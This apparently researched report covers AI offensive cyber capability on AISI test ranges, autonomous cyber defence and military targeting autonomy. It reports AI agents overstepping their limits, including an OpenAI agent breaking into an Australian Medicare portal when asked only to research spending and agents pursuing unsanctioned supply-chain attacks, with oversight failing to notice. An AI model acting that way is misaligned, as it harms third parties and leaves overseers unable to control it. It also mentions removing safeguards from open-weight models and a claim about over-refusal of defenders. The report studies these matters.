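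AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access.

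The range had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) says that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment, but AISI's account describes no such test. The model did fail on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. A newer version soon solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

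AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, up from nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

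### December 2026: a hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The Last Ones contained a deliberately planted route to a takeover, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy did not. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the network's research section, but not how to do it.

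| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Both Astra models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Csernatoni and Pawlak's claim in July that the most advanced systems struggled with long-term planning and recovering from errors is harder to maintain about a model that worked for a median of more than 42 hours and solved every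 run it completed.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists ways in which Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The computers had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

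A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, an advantage AISI had not intended. The runs are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do once it reaches a network's internal systems than of how easily it gets in from outside.

AISI also disabled the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results. Safeguards can fail, though, as Claude's did in 2025. The tests may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve, since AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

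Thirty such attacks, one for each target in the 2025 campaign, would cost about $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Nobody knows how many would succeed against real networks, but tests by the security company Irregular suggest that success would be uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

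OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which it expects a model to be able to attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating.

### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also attacked real systems outside their tests during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. Most of the models got in by basic methods. These attacks demonstrate less skill than those on the ranges, but they show that testers can lose control of where an attack goes.

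AISI reported that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment. It also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

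In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website when it had only been asked to research medical spending. Agents in security evaluations, by contrast, are told to attack a target.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

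| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date. | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email. | 84 |
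| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach. | 92 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI itself noticed the break-in, which it found while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People can't read that many runs as they happen, and OpenAI apparently had no automatic check that caught this one at the time. OpenAI said it began the review after a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the break-in.

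OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the agency, and did so by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email went unread for 35.5 hours, long enough for two GPT-6.2 Astra runs of median length on Zero Energy. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, but Services Australia didn't ask the company for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny.

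The known harm was limited. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. But if the break-in had been more damaging and the agency had depended on the same warning, it couldn't have contained the break-in any sooner.

The government made the breach public by 24 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Australia now plans to make AI companies report hacks.

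OpenAI could have stopped its agent, and Services Australia could have closed the portal. Oversight failed because OpenAI didn't know what the agent was doing and Services Australia didn't know that anything was wrong.

### Test results and recorded attacks

On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had yet appeared. That report came almost two months before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is weak evidence about attacks in December. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations in response to the Zero Energy results, but those results concern capability and don't establish that attacks have increased.

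Restricted access may explain part of the gap. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to a group of companies and organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws first. Public models have safeguards, and their providers can ban accounts. The record number of fixes may also have closed some openings that attackers would have used.

These barriers may not last. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat closed models'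 more recent jumps in ability.

The number of recorded attacks may also be too low. Services Australia learned of its break-in from an email, which a criminal or a spy would not have sent. Even when victims detect an intrusion, they may not be able to tell from the traces whether a person or an agent carried it out. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the 2025 campaign because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's service. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no AI company would have seen those requests.

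## Should defensive AI act against attackers without asking a person?

An attacker's agent can try one method after another without risking its owner's systems, but a defender's agent works on systems that people depend on, so its mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. Whether a defender's agent should act without asking a person depends mainly on what it would do and how easily someone could undo it. For example, disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes is less drastic and easier to undo than breaking into a server in another country.

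### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas attacked and defended the same set of programs without any human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest and offered nearly $4 million in prizes. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

Each system had to find flaws in the programs, write attacks that worked on its rivals' copies and repair its own. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced together how DARPA scored each program in each round:

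**score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation**

The formula multiplied scores for availability, security and evaluation. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repaired program broke or used too many resources. The other two ranged from 1 to 2. Security was highest if no rival's attack succeeded, and evaluation rose with the system's own successful attacks. A perfect system earned 400 points. A system that did nothing earned 200, or 100 if a rival had a working attack. A patch that doubled security but halved availability gained nothing.

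Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Its co-founder Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem found flaws through fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one crashes it, and symbolic execution, which works out which inputs would reach a particular part of the code. Mayhem then wrote several patches and replayed test inputs to check that the program still worked. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it calculated that an attack was likely.

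This caution seems to have helped. According to a talk at ISSISP (2017), a security summer school, Mayhem ranked sixth of seven for security and sixth for evaluation, but first for availability. Mechaphish, the best attacker and second-best defender, came fifth for availability and third overall.

Mayhem's low ranks are partly due to a breakdown. It took too long to receive data and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, but still won with 270,042 points. fuzyll calculated that a system that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. By the same figures, Mayhem built its entire lead over that inactive system in the first 40 rounds. The estimate may be too high, since some attacks could have arrived after every real rival had patched the flaw.

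Mayhem then entered the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference against 14 human teams. The organiser, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), placed it last with 72,047 points, compared with the winners' 113,555. But Mayhem finished less than 2% behind the next-lowest team and had led some human teams at times. Brumley, who also mentored the winning team, recalls a line of code that its members suspected was vulnerable but couldn't exploit. Mayhem produced a working attack on it in a fraction of a second. People were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

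### The AI Cyber Challenge and a contest with attackers

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), notes that the programs in the 2016 contest were simplified and ran on an artificial computer architecture, while the new contest used real open-source software of the kind hospitals and power companies rely on. Seven systems, now equipped with language models, worked for about 143 hours without human help.

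According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost an average of about $152.

The contest had no attackers and no live services, so a bad patch lost a team points instead of causing an outage. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that most teams' patches were more than 75% accurate, but two teams' were only 31.7% and 23.3% accurate, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks. One of the two, Theori, lost second place because of the resulting penalty.

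Reliability mattered even more, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to systems that broke down under the load. Two strong entrants began to do worse, probably after one large project filled their disks. Another submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed permanently. If a company left its defence to such a system over a long weekend, the system might stop on the first day without anyone noticing until staff returned.

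Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI attackers and defenders together in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), in 23 contests where agents tried to break into some machines and protect others. Defenders patched flaws in 54.3% of cases, and attackers gained entry in 28.3%. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when a patch counted only if the service kept running, and to 15.2% when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Under either condition, the difference between defenders and attackers was no longer statistically significant. Patching and breaking in are different tasks, so the rates don't show which side would win a long fight.

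### The NCSC's argument

In September 2026, the senior official Dave Chismon argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers can. Martin reports the argument, which has five steps:

1. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, and success is obvious. The exploit works, or the planted software reports back.
2. Automated tools do well when they get such a clear signal.
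3. Defence often has no clear success state. A quiet network may be safe, or the intruder may be hiding.
4. A failed attack may simply achieve nothing, but a failed defence can break the live system it was meant to protect. A patch can take down remote access for all staff, and a firewall rule can block a business function.
5. Since mistakes are costly and success is hard to measure, a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

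Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that disables the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Therefore, attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

The fourth step is the strongest, and both the 2016 scores and Balassone and colleagues' results support it. The third step is only partly right. A defender can test a patch by replaying an attack against the patched program, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. A failed attack can also reveal the attacker.

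The last step goes too far if it covers every action. A person can answer for a rule, such as "disconnect any laptop that starts encrypting shared files", without approving each use of it. Chismon's own advice allows for this. The blog post lists five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. It suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts.

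The NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system in which "red" agents probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend them. Network owners would stay in control. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the plan has no timetable and includes fully autonomous repair, which doesn't exist yet. So the agency objects to relying on autonomous defence now, but not to the idea itself.

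### The case for acting at once

The main argument for letting defensive AI act without asking a person is that attackers can keep moving while it waits for approval. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first break-in and their move to another machine. The average for criminal intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest in 2025 took 27 seconds.

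Suppose an alert arrives at 3 am. The analyst on call takes 10 minutes to see it, 15 to understand it and 5 to get permission to disconnect the machine. By then, the average intruder has spread to another machine, so the analyst has at least two to deal with. A faster analyst might beat the average intruder, but nobody can confidently review an alert in 27 seconds.

Waiting also has a cost that an approval rule can hide. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that immediate action would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better than leaving the machine alone if

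**p × L > (1 − p) × C**

Suppose that disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work and that stopping an intruder there saves $200,000. The company should act if the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%. Even if only one alarm in a hundred is real, acting on all hundred costs $19,800 for the 99 false alarms and prevents a $200,000 loss. For a payment server, a mistaken shutdown might cost $500,000 and a timely one might save $1 million. The agent should act there only if the chance of a real attack is above one-third, and a short human check could be worth the delay.

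People without a product to sell also make this case. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin argues that a defence loses its speed advantage once it needs human approval. Breaking Defense reports that Peter Anstee, a senior Australian cyber official, has questioned whether a person in the loop can ever keep up with an AI-guided attack.

Many of the most confident claims come from vendors. Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring and controlling AI, predicts in *Why AI Defense Has to Become Autonomous* that autonomous defence will be mainstream within three to five years. It also reports that models refuse security questions 2.7 times more often when the person asking claims to be an authorised defender. If that is right, safeguards meant for attackers are slowing down defenders.

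In Defence Connect's *Cyber loyal wingmen*, Tom Scully of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, says that penetration testing that had taken two years took three weeks with Anthropic's Mythos model. The article presents agents as the way for defenders to match attackers. Both his claim and CrowdStrike's breakout times deserve some caution, because reports of fast attacks help security companies sell fast products. The breakout times also come from intrusions that CrowdStrike happened to investigate.

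Breakout time ends when the intruder reaches a second machine, which may be long before any permanent harm, so people can have time to intervene even when it is short. AI-run attacks have so far taken much longer than a short breakout time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardened test network. According to the newsletter geomastery, the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved more than 17,600 actions over four days, or about three a minute. Nobody could have reviewed each action, but people had time to stop the attack once they noticed it.

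Speed is therefore a good argument for letting an agent contain an intruder, because containment gives people time to decide what to do next. It is a weaker argument for letting the agent make lasting repairs, and it doesn't justify a counter-attack.

### What a false alarm costs

| Defensive act | Can someone undo it? | Cost of a false alarm | Who should authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | Yes, by dismissing it | An analyst's time and some trust in later alerts | No approval needed |
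| Isolating a machine | Usually, by reconnecting it | Lost work on a laptop, possible danger on hospital or factory equipment | The owner in advance for ordinary machines, a person each time for critical ones |
| Changing or patching live systems | Sometimes | An outage or lost data on every system changed | The person responsible for the service, after testing |
| Acting on someone else's network | Often not | Harm to an innocent party, perhaps abroad | The network's owner, or a state authority with legal power to act |

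People who get too many alerts learn to ignore them. Staff can also miss an alert that doesn't stand out, as happened at Knight Capital. An agent can help by combining related alerts and explaining why they matter.

Isolating machines from the network is the best candidate for action without human approval, provided the owner limits it. Disconnecting one laptop is a nuisance, but disconnecting 5,000 at once shuts down the company. An attacker who knows what triggers isolation could also fake signs of an intrusion on an important server to make the agent disconnect it. The owner can reduce both risks by listing machines the agent must never isolate without approval and capping how many it may isolate in an hour. Each isolation could also expire unless a person renews it.

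Changes to live systems are harder to reverse. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's defensive software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. An AI agent that could patch thousands of machines at once could make the same kind of mistake, though none was involved in that case. An agent can safely write and test a patch by itself, then install it on a few machines while a person decides about the rest. If attackers are already using the flaw that the patch fixes, the owner may reasonably accept more risk, or have the agent block access to the affected program until someone has checked the patch.

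Government guidance broadly follows this division. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and for destructive or irreversible ones, such as restoring a system or rolling back its data. It also suggests that when several incidents happen together, AI run prepared responses at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI should propose a response for a person to review.

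The term "state-changing" is too broad to settle the middle cases. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so a reader could conclude that it always needs approval, but it could also count as a prepared response. According to NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the NCSC helped write this guidance, which allows more automation than Chismon's claim that a person must weigh each action.

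Acting on someone else's network can go wrong even with a court's permission. In 2014, Microsoft obtained a US court order to take over internet addresses run by the company No-IP, because criminals were using some of them to control infected computers. A technical error also cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers. People had planned that operation and could correct it within days, but an agent acting by itself might not know whom it had harmed.

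### Hitting back at the wrong party

Attackers rarely work from their own computers. They rent servers under false names or take over other people's machines, often in another country. The address an attack comes from is therefore poor evidence of who is behind it.

This uncertainty could lead two automated defences into a conflict. Suppose a criminal group takes over a hospital's server in country B and uses it to attack a power company in country A. Country A's defence traces the attack to the hospital and disables the server. Country B's defence detects an intrusion from a government network in A but no sign of the criminals, so it disables the computers used for the intrusion. Country A's system treats this as confirmation that B was hostile from the start and widens its response.

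Each system has followed its rules and accurately recorded being attacked. The criminals may have left after the first step. In the SIPRI essay's scenario, two states' agents escalate a fight that one of them started, but here neither government had attacked the other before their systems responded.

Working out who launched a cyberattack usually takes far longer than an exchange of attacks between AI agents would. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 spying campaign, even though it had the group's requests to Claude. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had planted clues that pointed to North Korean hackers. US prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers with the attack until October 2020.

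Automatic retaliation can also go wrong because an AI agent may carry out an attack that the person or company it works for did not intend. If Australia's Medicare portal had struck back automatically in June 2026, it would have hit systems used by OpenAI, which had not ordered the break-in. Inferring hostile intent from the intrusion would have been a mistake, even if the agent had been traced correctly.

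No case of two automated defences provoking each other across a border has been publicly documented, but this is only modest reassurance because governments keep such operations secret. In the 2016 contest, machines attacked one another and responded to one another's patches for hours, but the rules confined them to an isolated network and to programs that nobody depended on.

Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could block attacks and strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers could route their traffic through an innocent country. The agency has not publicly confirmed the program.

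The loop can occur only if both systems act outside their own networks. If country A's defence had only blocked traffic from the hospital's server, country B's would have detected a lost connection, not an intrusion. Blocking the server would also have protected the power company from it as quickly as disabling it. The criminals could have switched to another server in either case. Officials in A could then have asked B to shut the server down, or spent the following days finding out who was using it.

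## How much do armed forces already leave to machines?

Software now helps with almost every stage of a US air strike, from spotting the target to judging the damage. US commanders say that people still make the final decision to shoot. A few weapons can fire without a human decision, and at least one of them dates from the early 1990s. Observers disagree about whether some newer weapons have done so in battle.

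### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

The main US targeting program is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to have AI sort through drone video. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

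The table shows what would happen in Maven after a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. It draws on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and on the steps of US targeting in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). The automatic ranking and the new target lists come from Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

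| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Labels the truck and draws a yellow box around it | Analysts check the label |
| Rank | Combines the sighting with radar, signals and other data, and ranks it among other targets | Intelligence staff maintain the target database and a "no strike" list of places such as schools |
| Recommend | Proposes aircraft and weapons, ranked by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel | A specialist matches weapons to the target, and a lawyer advises on the consequences |
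| Fire | Passes on the order | A commander approves the strike |
| Steer | Guides many weapons to the target | An operator may watch or correct the flight |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and drafts a new target list | Staff watch the results and choose what to strike next |

In this example, a person still selects the truck and orders the strike, as Pentagon policy requires. An autonomous weapon would do both itself.

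### The Pentagon's three levels

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

| Level | What the weapon does once activated | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | On the loop |
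| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator | Out of the loop |

Weapons at the second level are officially a type of autonomous weapon, so people who argue about "autonomous weapons" may not mean the same thing. Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, can operate at this level.

The loop positions match the weapon categories only roughly. A semi-autonomous missile may track its target, time its own launch and then home in on it. The person who chooses the target is in the loop at that point, but may be unable to call the missile back a minute later.

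Under the definition, an operator can also select a group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case the definition doesn't settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm searches the area for individual tanks, it may attack some that the operator never selected.

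### Four disputed cases

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its operators decide where to send it and what kind of target it seeks, but the drone finds the individual radar itself. It shows that an autonomous weapon doesn't need modern AI if its targets broadcast a recognisable signal.

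The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, became famous through a 2021 United Nations report on Libya's civil war. The report described drones that hunted supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. The lack of a data link doesn't prove that the drones were fully autonomous, because an operator could have selected a target before losing contact.

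In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. Because operators picked the target groups, the drones were semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, although software may have chosen which aircraft in a group to hit.

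Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a modern autonomous weapon used in combat. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent, saying in one place that no one has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest with the V2U, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, it doesn't show how often the V2U has chosen a target unaided.

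### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most drones need a constant link to an operator. *Defining Autonomy* calls this link the tether. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can break it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so each army has a strong reason to jam the other's links and to build drones that can work without a link.

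Saving labour is another reason armed forces leave tasks to machines. When a pilot flies a drone using its camera feed, a single strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer and the commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses its link to its operator. It can abandon the attack, continue towards the target the operator selected, or look for a new one. A drone that continues is still semi-autonomous, while one that looks for a new target is autonomous. But software that can recognise the chosen tank after a break in contact can probably recognise other tanks too, so making a semi-autonomous drone autonomous may take only a small change.

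Jamming also weakens supervision, because an operator on the loop needs a communications link to stop an attack. A supervised weapon that keeps going after losing contact therefore strikes without supervision.

### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

The same drone can belong to different levels depending on its settings. Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in 2023 its chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on each attack, which puts a person in the loop.

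Earlier versions of another US drone, the Switchblade 600, could pursue a selected target after losing contact. Operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

In these cases, people chose to use less autonomy than the machine offered. An inspector examining a captured Altius would learn what it could do, but not whether its last user had required approval for each attack. A commander under pressure could also relax that requirement much faster than a factory could build a new weapon. The Pentagon partly allows for this by generally requiring senior officials to approve any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

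### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

One thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how much human attention each target got, because many people worked at once and planners can prepare target files before a war. The scale and pace seem new, but several armed forces had already used AI in targeting for years, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

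Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Defense One reported that Claude didn't recommend targets directly and served as an interface that helped other parts of Maven work together. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude wasn't connected to anything that could launch a weapon. These accounts can all be true, because a program that summarises and sorts information can influence a decision without controlling a missile. DefenseScoop reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, didn't name the AI systems it used.

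On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had divided the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence records still listed the building as military. Officials told the New York Times that human error in wartime was a more likely cause than new technology. Klare says AI's role is unclear, but also reports a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

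Defense One argues that the targeting process had become too fast for people to validate. That is plausible but unproven. A slower campaign could have used the same outdated record, and the building's use had changed at least nine years earlier, so the people responsible for the database had plenty of time to correct it before the war. But speed can leave people fewer chances to notice an old mistake before it leads to a strike.

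### The Agent Network and the new command

Maven mostly responds to its users' requests. The Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, adds AI agents that watch operational systems continuously, scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The US commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America are the first partners, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. The Pentagon says the agents make no targeting or strike decisions.

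Pentagon staff had already taken up simpler agents quickly. In the five weeks after Google gave them a tool for building agents, they created more than 100,000, for work such as analysing images and drafting reports.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a separate effort, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the schedule in a memo of 30 November:

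| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Creating a command of this kind requires a law, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. Despite the command's name, its stated mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and in many unmanned systems an operator still chooses every target.

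### Agentic warfare

"Agentic warfare" means using AI agents to plan and carry out several steps of a military operation, as well as to gather information for people. Scale AI, a company that promotes the idea, describes agents as teammates that offer commanders possible courses of action. Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, goes further in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), arguing that commanders should treat agents as subordinates that receive a mission and keep pursuing it when cut off from headquarters.

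Rules written for single weapons fit poorly with groups of AI agents that divide up the work. Suppose one agent picks 40 targets from 5,000 detections, a second assigns a drone to each, and an officer approves the whole list with one click. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drones would probably count as semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected their targets. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, such as the agents that made most of the choices, and it also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

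*Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat targeting software as a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human action. Read literally, this definition would exclude the two agents in the example, because they need the officer's click. But the paper's stated aim is also to include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

Nichols accepts that responsibility stays with the commander, because an agent has no career to lose and can't have criminal intent in law. The commander may therefore have to answer for orders that one agent gave another and no person wrote. Agents running on the same model can also share a hidden flaw and fail together. For these reasons, Nichols would start by using agents in intelligence and cyber operations, and would not use them for physical force.

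### The military case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Supporters add that slow headquarters are vulnerable. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, another CSIS publication, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that large staffs built on a 200-year-old model are too slow and that China plans to disrupt them with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. They say smaller staffs with AI could produce better options in minutes instead of days, but they still want people to verify the recommendations and take over if the networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, so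 neither organization is neutral.

The volume of data is a stronger argument. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, recalls that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army team of about 20 used Maven to match the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Success in an exercise doesn't guarantee success in combat, but software that searches the data for people could leave them more time to think.

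### When approval becomes a formality

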